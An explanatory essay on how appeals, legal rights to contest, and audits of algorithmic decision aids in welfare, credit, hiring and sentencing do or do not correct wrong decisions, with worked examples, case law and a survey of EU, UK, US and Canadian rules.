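# Appeals and audits of algorithmic decision aids: which ones change outcomes

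## How a scored decision is made, challenged and checked

A decision aid is software that gives a score, flag or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Benefit offices use these tools to pick out claims for investigation, courts use them when deciding whom to release, insurers when deciding what to pay for, and employers when sorting job applicants. Someone who gets a bad result can often appeal by asking the organisation or an outside body to review the decision. An audit is a systematic check of how a tool or decision process treats many cases, carried out by the operator, a hired auditor, a public body or outsiders. Many laws provide for appeals and audits. How often either one changes an outcome is harder to establish, partly because people define a changed outcome differently, and partly because wrong decisions that no one challenges leave little evidence.

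### One claim, from data entry to audit

In an invented case, Irene works part-time and claims a monthly housing benefit. She declares her earnings on a form, and a clerk links the form to the payroll records that her employer files with the tax authority. In March the employer filed a correction, but the agency's database kept both the original and the corrected entry, so her record now shows twice what she earned. Irene knows her earnings but cannot see the record, and the agency has no reason to doubt it.

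Overnight, a program that the agency bought from a contractor compares the two figures and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a claimant has undeclared income. Irene scores 0.81, above the agency's threshold of 0.7, so a recommendation to refuse appears on her file. The contractor holds the model and the data used to build it, while the agency holds the inputs, the threshold and the score. The next morning, an official opens the file, sees the score and two earnings figures that do not match, and refuses the claim. Unless the official writes down how much the score counted, no one else will know. The letter to Irene does not mention a score. It gives the mismatch with "official records" as the reason and sets a deadline for requesting a review.

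Administrative law, the body of rules for challenging government decisions, determines what happens next. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) sets out the steps in Australia. The agency notifies the person of the decision and explains how to seek review. The person can request a statement of reasons, which should contain the findings of fact, the evidence behind them and the reasons for the decision. Internal review by the same agency usually comes first. An outside tribunal can then reconsider the facts, the law and the policy, and make a new decision. A court on judicial review can consider only whether the process was lawful. If it was not, the court sends the case back to the original decision maker.

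Irene's internal reviewer opens the same file, with the same doubled figure in it, and upholds the refusal. At the tribunal, she produces her payslips. The panel is the first to see the agency's record alongside her own papers, and it reverses the decision without needing to see the model.

Two years later an auditor pulls every refusal from that year and notices that claimants whose employers filed corrections have improbably high recorded earnings. The tribunal could not have seen that pattern in one case. But the auditor has no payslips and cannot tell from the database what any one claimant actually earned. Lyons and colleagues argue that reviewing individual algorithmic decisions may not reveal a bias that runs through the whole system, and that an auditing programme may suit that task better.

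Information can be scattered in real cases as it was in Irene's. In the dispute that led to *OQ v Land Hessen*, a 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a woman in Germany was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The lender could not have told her the factors and weights either, because companies that buy scores generally don't have that information.

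### Where the line between aid and automation blurs

On paper, the program in Irene's case was a decision aid, whereas an automated decision takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. Where an exception applies, the person still has the right to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Those rights do not cover a decision that an official really makes with a tool's help, although a benefit claimant may still have the ordinary administrative appeal.

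Suppose Irene's official signs 300 recommendations in a working day of seven and a half hours, which leaves 90 seconds for each. The official is allowed to override the tool, meaning to depart from its recommendation, and occasionally does. It is then unclear whether the official or the tool is making the decisions.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out a test for human involvement in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The involvement is meaningful if the person reviews the decision while it can still change, can influence the result, has the authority to alter it, understands the system and its limits, and takes the relevant data into account. The ICO wants this for every decision about a person, because spot checks leave some people's cases unchecked. Irene's official has the authority and probably the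 training. Whether they take the data into account depends on the file, since 90 seconds is enough to notice a missing signature but not to reconcile two payroll entries.

In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that most of the employers it dealt with on recruitment believed their scoring tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated otherwise. In one case study, a hiring manager can open every candidate's score and answers, but concentrates on the "green" candidates and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, although a human clicked the button. The same manager has therefore made both kinds of decision with the same tool, so each decision has to be classified separately. Candidates whom the tool scores badly are the least likely to get a human decision.

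The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), by contrast, held that producing a score is already an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low SCHUFA score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. By the CJEU's reasoning, Irene's 0.81 might itself be the decision, and the official's signature a formality. That is a question of fact about how officials behave. A low override rate would not be enough to prove it, because a careful official with an accurate tool would also rarely override it.

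A Dutch court considering SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, accepted that a risk report significantly affected the person it named but found that it had no legal effect. The court gave no opinion on whether the report met the definition of an automated decision in Article 22 of the GDPR, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a company can fulfil the EU AI Act's duties on human oversight, including making staff aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision), and still make automated decisions in the sense of Article 22.

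UK rules on solely automated decisions changed on 5 February 2026, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They now permit such decisions by default, provided that the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. Critics cited in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) object that the scheme rewards token human involvement, since an organisation that can point to a human reviewer escapes the safeguards. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft guidance on 29 May. In the EU, the European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. The digital rights group EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states sit, appeared to drop those changes.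 The Council approved its position on the wider reform on 21 October 2026, but The Paypers, in *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, reported that Parliament had yet to adopt one, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

### Evidence that reopens a decision and evidence that reverses it

Contestability is the degree to which the person a decision is about can challenge it, have someone review it and, if it is wrong, get it reversed. A person can understand a decision without being able to contest it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a loan applicant who knows why the lender turned her down but cannot test whether the lender was right. Contestability also differs from what computer scientists call recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time, because recourse assumes the decision was correct. Telling Irene to earn less would be recourse, but it would not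 help her because she never earned the money.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes two standards of evidence for challenging a decision. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to begin a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the original decision. Irene's letter pointing out that the agency's figure is exactly double her usual pay should trigger a review, and her payslips should overturn the refusal. An agency that demands the payslips before it will open a review has merged the two standards, and people who cannot yet see their own record will struggle to get a review.

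Huang and Grote assume full automation and set aside cases where a human has the final say. They have good reason to, because an official can misuse a sound recommendation or make up for a poor one, so a claimant may have to look into both the tool and the official. The two standards still apply in those cases, though, because they concern the decision and not the system that produces it.

Whether a challenge clears the higher bar depends on what "wrong" means. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two senses. A decision is normatively incorrect if it does not match the facts, as when a school fails a student for cheating when the student did not cheat. It is epistemically incorrect if the person's true data do not justify it at the level of risk the decision maker has chosen to accept. Suppose that 80 of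 every 100 claimants with a certain accurate record have undeclared income, and that the agency flags anyone whose probability of having it is above 70 per cent. Flagging all 100 is epistemically correct, but normatively incorrect for the 20 who have no undeclared income.

This makes explanations less useful as a remedy, though much of the technical literature has favoured them. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the result, such as "the program would not have flagged you if your recorded earnings had been £150 lower". Irene may find it absurd that so small a difference matters. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if she is right, she has shown only that the model goes wrong for someone with data close to hers. Most models go wrong in some cases, and the decision about her could still be correct.

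Huang and Grote are somewhat more hopeful, largely because they ask only for enough information to trigger a review. A rejected applicant who learns that the model would have accepted an otherwise identical white candidate has solid grounds to demand one. But many counterfactuals are true of any decision, and the organisation can choose which to disclose. For errors in the data, they recommend simply showing people the record and asking whether it is right.

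Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence warrant a reversal. The first is a wrong input, such as Irene's doubled earnings, if the correct figure would have changed the result. The second is relevant evidence that was not among the model's inputs, such as a letter from the employer explaining a one-off payment. The third is conflicting results from equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices, and different choices can yield models that are equally accurate overall but give different results for a particular person. If six of ten such models flag Irene and four do not, the estimated chance that the flag is epistemically incorrect is at least 40 per cent, assuming that her data are accurate and that there is no reason to prefer the model in use. That looks like a strong reason to review her case but a weaker reason to reverse the decision, since most of the models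 still flag her and a benefit office can usually ask for the payslips.

### What counts as a changed outcome

When the tribunal reverses Irene's refusal, it changes the decision in her case. Her file is enough to prove it.

The agency may still treat the next claimant the same way. The duplicate entries are still in the database, and next month the program will flag other people for the same reason. Later decisions by the same system change only if someone repairs the data or the model, or instructs officials to check for corrected payroll entries. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that proper contestation requires reviewers to have access to the record and a visible path from their rulings to remedies and changes in policy. Showing that later decisions have changed requires comparing many decisions made before and after the repair or instruction.

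Outcomes also include what happens in people's lives. Irene wanted to keep her flat, and if the tribunal took eight months she may have lost it anyway. For other tools, the relevant outcome is health, crime or income. To find out whether a tool or safeguard affects these outcomes, researchers have to follow people over time, ideally in a randomised trial. Such a trial assigns the tool to cases or officials by chance, so researchers can attribute later differences to it. A challenge can change one kind of outcome without changing the others. For example, an agency might quietly fix its database after an audit but never repay the people it had wrongly refused.

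### The correction rate

For decisions in individual cases, the most useful single number is the correction rate, the share of all wrong adverse decisions that end up reversed. It is the product of two shares:

correction rate = share of wrong decisions appealed × share of those appeals that succeed

Suppose that Irene's agency refuses 1,000 claims in a year and that 200 of the refusals are wrong, meaning the claimant was legally entitled to the money. Of those 200 people, 30 (15 per cent) appeal, and 24 of the 30 (80 per cent) win. The correction rate, which is the share of wrong refusals that end in a reversal, is 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, or 12 per cent. The other 176 people don't get the money they are entitled to.

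Agencies and tribunals are more likely to publish the reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer fully or partly overturns. If another ten people appeal against correct refusals and all lose, the reversal rate is 24 out of 40, or 60 per cent. In this example, one refusal in five is wrong and appeals catch about one in eight of those, so it would be a mistake to read the 60 per cent as proof that the appeal system works well or that most refusals are wrong.

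The figures differ because of a selection effect, meaning that the cases people appeal are different from the cases they don't. Irene, for example, appealed because she had kept her payslips. If only the five claimants with the clearest paperwork had appealed and all had won, the reversal rate would have been 100 per cent and the correction rate 2.5 per cent.

By the same formula, more appeals from wrongly refused claimants can raise the correction rate further than better tribunal decisions can. If 30 of these claimants appeal, a flawless tribunal would raise the rate from 12 to only 15 per cent. If 100 appealed and their success rate fell to 60 per cent, the correction rate would reach 30 per cent, even though the tribunal's record would look worse.

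The 200 wrong refusals are hard to count because appeal records contain nothing about the people who did not appeal. To estimate the number, someone has to draw a random sample of refusals, appealed or not, and decide them again with full evidence. If 20 of 100 sampled refusals turned out to be wrong, the estimated total would be between about 130 and 270. If the 24 reversals were all correct, the correction rate would then be between roughly 9 and 18 per cent.

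## The case for a personal right to challenge

Most wrong decisions stand if nobody challenges them, so one view holds that protection should start with the person affected. On this view, anyone who loses money, work or a home partly because of a score should learn why, have a chance to answer, and get a reply from someone able to change the decision. American law treats this as part of due process, the constitutional rule that government must follow fair procedures before it takes something away from a person. The leading due process case on welfare is older than any of the tools now in dispute.

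### A hearing before the payments stop

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) began with twenty New Yorkers whose welfare payments officials had stopped or were about to stop. Under the city's procedure, recipients got a letter with reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. They could add a written statement, but they could not appear in person or question anyone whose statements the city had relied on. They could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped, with back pay if they won.

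The Court held that the agency must offer a hearing before it cuts off someone's welfare. People on welfare have few other resources, and someone trying to find money for food and rent is poorly placed to challenge an agency. The agency must give its reasons in good time and let recipients speak, confront adverse witnesses, and bring a lawyer. The person who decides must not have taken part in the original decision, and must state the reasons and the evidence.

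The footnotes to the judgment show that a right to challenge a decision can be only loosely connected to the result. State rules required a hearing within ten working days of a request, and counsel conceded that officials did not keep to the time limits. Yet most of the plaintiffs got a hearing or their payments back while the lawsuit was running. Officials had stopped Juan DeJesus's payments for refusing drug counselling, although he said he did not use drugs. They resumed the payments the day after he filed his complaint, and the record did not show that anyone had determined whether he used drugs.

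American administrative law gives a hearing to a person whose own circumstances are at issue, and gives the public a chance to comment on general rules. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron argued that benefits software both makes rules and decides individual cases, without either safeguard. In Colorado, programmers changed more than 900 rules while turning them into code for the state's benefits system.

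Citron's example is a sixty-year-old woman who has lost her flat, stayed with her sister for two weeks and now lives on the street. She is homeless under federal law, which can mean more food stamps. The system prompts the caseworker to enter whether she is a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy required, and then classifies her as not homeless. She cannot tell whether the caseworker misunderstood the stay with her sister or a programmer wrote the wrong rule, so she does not know what to argue.

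In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) proposed a right, modelled on due process, to contest AI decisions, including those made by private companies. They classify such rights in two ways. A right can set precise rules, such as a thirty-day deadline for a reply, or a looser standard, such as a fair review. It can guarantee only a procedure, or also specify when the person must win. The GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions but does not say how, or on what grounds they must succeed. A company could therefore offer a procedure that rarely reverses a decision and still claim to comply.

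### Four premises and their critics

The case for a personal right to challenge rests on four premises, each open to dispute: some errors are specific to one person, that person knows facts missing from the file, challenges expose faults that affect others, and organisations owe people an answer.

Robert Johnson, a US Army major, shared his name with a man convicted of plotting to bomb a Hindu temple. The government's "No Fly" list apparently gave airport staff only a name, and Citron reports that they pulled Johnson aside more than fifteen times. A low overall error rate would not have helped him. But the software would make the same mistake with other Robert Johnsons, and discrimination may show up only when someone compares thousands of decisions. Kaminski and Urban therefore want an individual right in addition to rules for whole systems. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and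 Data Governance* goes further and proposes several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. The individual right works best for correcting wrong facts about one person and least well for challenging a bias that people can't see from their own files.

Major Johnson also knew the decisive fact, that he was someone else. Affected people often know such facts, and asking them takes little effort. But they can supply the right fact only if they know what the organisation believes about them. Seven Houston teachers and their union sued their school district in 2014 over performance scores that could cost teachers their jobs. The company that produced the scores treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, so the teachers had no clear idea how the scores had been calculated, according to Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021). A federal judge let their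 due-process claim go forward in 2017, and the district settled.

Bad notices cause the same problem on a larger scale. Colorado's system sent one family 71 conflicting notices about their health coverage in six months. According to a report Citron cites, more than 70 per cent of paternity findings in Los Angeles County came by default, without the man contesting them, and more than a fifth of those defaults involved innocent people.

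Citron would improve the notice and keep the hearing. Every system would have an audit trail recording the facts and rules behind each step, so the agency could write a specific notice. Hearing officers would be trained in automation bias and have to explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer. These proposals are sensible, but claimants would still depend on records that an agency may not hand over and on reviewers who may defer to the computer as readily as the first official did. Johnson filed claim after claim, and the stops continued. People also differ in their ability to complain, as Pursuit notes from submissions to an Australian government consultation, and few may try.

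A challenge can help people who never bring one, and the dispute over how to count that gain is largely about money. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much procedure to require by weighing the person's interest, the likely gain in accuracy and the cost to the government. Paying an expert to read a benefits program's code would usually fail that test, because the expert costs more than the benefit at stake. Citron objects that the test counts the whole cost but only one person's share of the gain. Fuller hearings for suspended schoolchildren add a cost with every suspension, whereas a programmer has to fix a faulty line of code only once.

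Suppose an expert charges $30,000, a refused benefit is worth $3,000, and the chance of finding a fault is one in two. For a single claimant, the expected gain is $1,500. If the same fault would otherwise cause 100 wrong refusals, the expected gain is $150,000, five times the expert's fee. The larger gain depends on the agency repairing the code, because paying only the claimant does nothing for the other 99 people. In addition to hearings, Citron wanted vendors to publish their source code and agencies to test programs on invented cases with known answers, both before launch and whenever policy changed.

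An organisation that harms someone should give its reasons and listen to the response even when the decision is right, so the premise that people are owed an answer does not depend on how many errors a hearing corrects. One objection is that if reviewers uphold nearly every decision, the chance to speak may calm people without helping them, and the same money might prevent more errors if spent on better data. Defenders can reply that people failed by a more accurate system still have no reason to accept the result, and that an official who has to write down reasons for one person may notice when there aren't any. This is a good argument for requiring reasons but a weaker one for any given hearing, because a hearing that nobody can win shows little respect for the people who attend.

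### Fairness as people perceive it

Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested whether a right to contest makes a process look fairer. They recruited 279 adults online and kept 267 after attention checks. Each participant read one of 24 randomly assigned versions of a story about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. The versions varied whether Kim wanted the money for a house or a holiday, whether the bank explained the rejection, and whether a human oversaw the algorithm. They also varied whether Kim had no right to contest, a right to contest the initial decision, or a right to contest the decision-maker. Participants then rated the process on a scale from −3 to +3.

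Both kinds of right raised ratings of procedural fairness, with no significant difference between them. Contestability accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Human oversight of the original decision had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. Explanations improved a separate rating of how fairly the bank had informed Kim.

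Much of the gain from contestability came from one question, whether Kim could get the outcome corrected, which is close to asking whether an appeal existed. The average rating of whether Kim had a voice in the process rose from −1.84 with no right to contest to −0.81 and −0.65 with the two versions of that right. Participants still tended to think that Kim had no voice, and ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed below zero. An earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues tested several appeal designs and found that none improved perceived fairness, so even the effect on perception may depend on the setting.

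The ratings measured how fair the bank seemed, not whether appeals corrected its decisions. Kim was fictional and nobody appealed, so an appeal process that never reversed anything could have earned the same ratings. Telling people about a human reviewer did not make the bank look fairer, but that does not show that human reviewers miss errors.

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita Semperena, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examines what people would need in order to use such a right. It draws on interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes, who were asked about a scenario in which a public authority uses an algorithm to detect illegal holiday lets. They wanted cooperation in making sense of the decision, support in challenging it, and a proper account of who was responsible. A study of this size cannot show how common those needs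 are, or whether meeting them would reverse more decisions. But it suggests that many people will be disappointed by a right to challenge if they only get a form to fill in alone.

### Contesting a decision and adapting to it

A person who challenges a decision asks the organisation to change it, whereas recourse requires the person to change their own circumstances. Researchers sometimes treat recourse as a form of contestability anyway. A typical recourse program searches for the smallest change to someone's data that would move their score past the threshold. It considers only things the person can alter, so it may suggest paying off a debt but excludes factors such as age.

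Suppose a borrower, Tom, scores 55 with a lender that requires 60. His file contains another man's missed payment, which costs him ten points. According to the recourse program, clearing £2,000 of card debt would add five points. Doing so would get him the loan, but he would have paid to make up for someone else's mistake, and the false entry would stay on his file for other lenders to see. If he instead contests the entry and wins, his score rises to 65 and he qualifies without clearing the debt.

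People want this kind of advice. In the loan experiment, 34 of the 133 participants who were given no explanation said the bank should suggest an alternative course of action. Recourse is useful when the refusal was justified. If the refusal was unjustified, a later approval changes the outcome without correcting the error, so it should not count towards the correction rate.

### Which rights exist in December 2026

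Existing legal rights differ in whether they cover decision aids or only automated decisions, and in whether they grant an explanation, a review or both.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the affected person can get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg v. Kelly* | Ending US welfare payments | Notice with reasons and a prior hearing | In force |
| EU GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Automated decisions, including some scores | Explanation, human intervention, chance to contest | In force, with amendments pending |
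| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on listed high-risk systems, even if a person decides | Explanation | High-risk rules delayed to 2 December 2027 |
| UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention, chance to contest | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Decisions that a tool materially influences | Explanation, data correction, limited human review | Applies from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
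| California privacy regulations | Major business decisions without real human involvement | Notice, explanation, opt-out or human appeal | In force, but existing users have until 1 January 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR is, on paper, among the strongest of these rights. In the SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, the CJEU extended it to some credit scores because it feared a gap in protection, as the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* shows. If only the bank made a "decision", the agency that calculated the score would fall outside the article. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a person does not have to invoke it, according to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* by the law firm Bristows. The judgment did not reverse the loan refusal. The case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which still had to decide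 whether a German exemption allowed the scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the same Court decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, but not to hand over a formula, because most people could not understand it. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The judgment helps people like the borrower in SCHUFA, who could not find out the factors behind the score. But a company might satisfy it with a counterfactual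 explanation, and Freiesleben and colleagues showed that a counterfactual usually cannot prove the decision wrong.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a tool's output, in listed uses that include benefits, credit, hiring and education. The person affected can demand a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article gives no right to a review. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. For the listed uses, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules on what counts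 as high-risk are part of the postponed framework, so relying on Article 86 today would be risky for a claimant.

The UK's more permissive rules come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and UK courts do not have to follow SCHUFA because the CJEU decided it after Brexit. If a court found that the official was meaningfully involved during those 90 seconds, Irene would keep her ordinary benefit appeal but gain nothing from the new safeguards.

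The United States has no general federal right to contest a decision made with software, and due process binds only government. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, but on 14 May 2026 its governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law. The law covers decision aids because it applies whenever a tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. After an adverse decision, the organisation has thirty days to describe the tool's part in it. On request, the person can correct false personal data and have a trained reviewer reconsider the case. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence and must not default to the tool's output.

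The act has wide exceptions. An organisation must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and people can use the act to correct the data behind a score but not the score itself. The act doesn't cover some fraud-prevention technology, which might exclude a score like Irene's. A person who asks for a review and never gets one cannot sue under the act, although older laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply. Only the attorney general can enforce the new rights, normally after giving the organisation sixty days to fix the problem. For the first year, the legislature budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of a post for this work.

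Regulations from California's privacy agency apply to businesses but not to public bodies. A business must explain its use of the tool on request and let people opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. The rules do not apply if someone who understands the tool's output weighs it with other relevant information and has the power to change the result. From January, therefore, a rejected applicant could have a right to an explanation from an employer in Colorado but not from one in California, even if both used the same hiring tool and had equally careful managers checking it.

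## The case for checking the system instead of the single decision

A right to contest a decision protects only the people who use it. Edwards and Veale (2017) argued in *Slave to the Algorithm* that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use such rights well. They wanted less emphasis on individual rights and more on building better systems from the start and letting regulators and campaign groups review whole systems for accuracy and bias. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they asked whether the "right to an explanation" should give way to a "right to better decisions".

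### What individual challenges miss

Edwards and Veale compare explanations with online consent. Websites ask visitors to accept a privacy policy that few of them read, then treat the click as a free and informed choice. A right to an explanation could produce a similar "transparency fallacy", in which the organisation explains itself but the person still has no practical way to change the result. When Edwards and Veale wrote, the UK and many other EU countries had no general class action, in which many people sue together, and civil legal aid was shrinking. Some people also never learn that there is anything to contest, for example when a program selects who sees a job advert and leaves them out.

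A right may achieve little when one person uses it alone, however determined she is. Suppose she dislikes what a model infers about her and asks the company to delete her data from it. Models usually need many examples to learn a pattern, so removing one person's data would barely change the result. To change it, everyone in her group would have to make the same request, and they would first have to find each other. Edwards and Veale argue mainly from how consent and similar safeguards have worked. They give reason to expect that few people appeal, but they don't count how many do.

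A second problem would remain even if everyone appealed. Suppose an auditor groups a year of claimants at Irene's agency by whether they had one employer or several, then works out how many in each group were entitled to the benefit and how many of those the agency refused.

| Claimants | What every wrongly refused file shows | Entitled to the benefit | Entitled but refused | Wrong-refusal rate |
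|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | Score above 0.7, two earnings figures that differ | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Several employers | Score above 0.7, two earnings figures that differ | 500 | 40 | 8% |

Each of these 80 files contains a high score and a mismatch, which look like a fair reason to refuse. Yet the agency refuses entitled people with several employers at twice the rate of other entitled people. If all 80 appealed and won, the tribunal would see 40 people from each group and have no reason to suspect a difference. Someone would find it only by also counting the 1,420 entitled people whom the agency paid, who had nothing to appeal.

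The auditor cannot get this result just by comparing groups' refusal rates, because one group might really have more undeclared income. The auditor needs a sample of claims that have been decided again, as for the correction rate, but this sample must include paid claims as well as refusals.

A faulty rule in software also repeats the same mistake in every matching case, whereas a tired official's mistakes may vary from day to day. If the duplicate payroll entries cause 100 wrong refusals a month and the first tribunal ruling takes eight months, the agency will have wrongly refused 800 people, even if it repairs the database on the day of the ruling. A test with a few corrected payroll records before launch might have prevented all 800 refusals. Repetition alone doesn't settle who should look for the fault, since Citron used it to argue for fuller hearings. The reason to look before launch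 is that an appeal comes too late to prevent the refusals made while it is pending.

### Why Green would move the check to the institution

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight. Drawing on research into how people use algorithms, Green concluded that officials cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. If that is right, requiring human review does harm as well as failing to help, because it makes a poor tool look safe and shifts the blame onto junior staff.

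Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more careful, but holds the chief and the vendors, who had chosen to deploy the system, more responsible.

A court can make a similar mistake when it reviews a single case. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless. The court gave a reason to uphold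 one sentence but did not settle whether COMPAS was good enough to use in any courtroom.

Green proposes that an agency justify a tool in writing before using it, with evidence that the tool suits the decision and that officials decide better with it than without it. Developers would run experiments with members of the public, then with the officials who would use the tool. The agency would publish its report and could not use the tool until the public or an elected body approved. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which city departments submit reports and the council votes after a public meeting. None of the policies in Green's survey required testing officials and tools together before launch.

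A council can approve a bad tool, and its approval would make the tool harder to criticise. Green's plan depends on the quality of the evidence the council receives, and much of that evidence would have to come from audits.

### Four kinds of audit

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that an audit labelled "third-party" may be no different in practice from an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and has few obligations after the audit.

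In an **internal audit**, the operator's own staff check the system. At Irene's agency, staff could pull every input, score and final decision, which is more than any outsider is likely to get. With a sample of cases decided again, they could also produce the table above. The weakness of internal audits is in what staff choose to look for. Raji and colleagues cite critics who accused Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software company HireVue of concentrating on measuring fairness while neglecting harder problems, such as whether the product works at all. Staff who find a fault also have to persuade their managers to act, and those managers may have chosen the system. Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias.

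In a hired audit, an outside firm works under a contract that also determines what it can see. When HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, the auditors reviewed the documentation for one of its candidate assessments and did not independently evaluate the data or the models. An auditor with only documentation can notice that a procedure is missing but cannot calculate how often the system wrongly rejects people. HireVue also handled the publicity and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results. With full access, a hired auditor could find whatever an internal team could, and would have no colleagues to protect. But the client still decides what to change, unless a law or a customer's contract requires a change.

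**Regulatory audits.** A regulator can use legal powers to demand records and may be able to order changes. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can ban a system temporarily or permanently, and the largest fines reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Edwards and Veale warn that these authorities are often short of money and technical staff. Regulators that cannot inspect everyone often choose their targets from complaints, so whom they inspect again depends on who complains. Raji and colleagues cite research finding that residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems such as poor street conditions to their city.

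Public testers can also miss problems they don't measure. The US standards agency NIST, which is not a regulator, tests facial recognition by having companies run their models through a controlled interface, so the code stays secret. For years, it did not compare error rates between demographic groups. After outside researchers published their own test, NIST made the comparison and found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to get a false result.

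Researchers, journalists and campaign groups can test a public service without the operator's consent by sending it inputs and comparing the outputs, or by collecting what volunteers see on their screens. These tests can show that a system treats two groups differently, but usually not why, and they don't reveal what an official did with the output. Some systems can't be tested this way, because sending invented claims to a benefits office, for example, could be fraud. Testers may also face legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising system, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. Outsiders can't order a repair, so they need a court, a regulator or enough bad publicity to make the operator act.

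### Assessment before use in Canada

Audits of live systems happen after some people have been harmed. In an impact assessment, the operator identifies the risks before launch. The GDPR requires one for high-risk uses of personal data, and the operator must consult the regulator if the assessment shows a high risk. Edwards and Veale thought impact assessments more promising than a right to an explanation. However, organisations seldom publish them, although Canada's federal departments are required to.

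The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts a system into use. New systems have had to comply since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive also covers decision aids, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

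The assessment is an online questionnaire that the department answers itself, at the design stage and again before launch. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026) lists 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. A department that scores at least 80 per cent on precautions gets 15 per cent off its risk score. The final percentage puts the system in one of four levels, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as those for peer review and human involvement in decisions.

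Suppose a department's system scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53 per cent, which puts it in Level III. If it also scores 62 of the 77 points for precautions, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and it drops to Level II.

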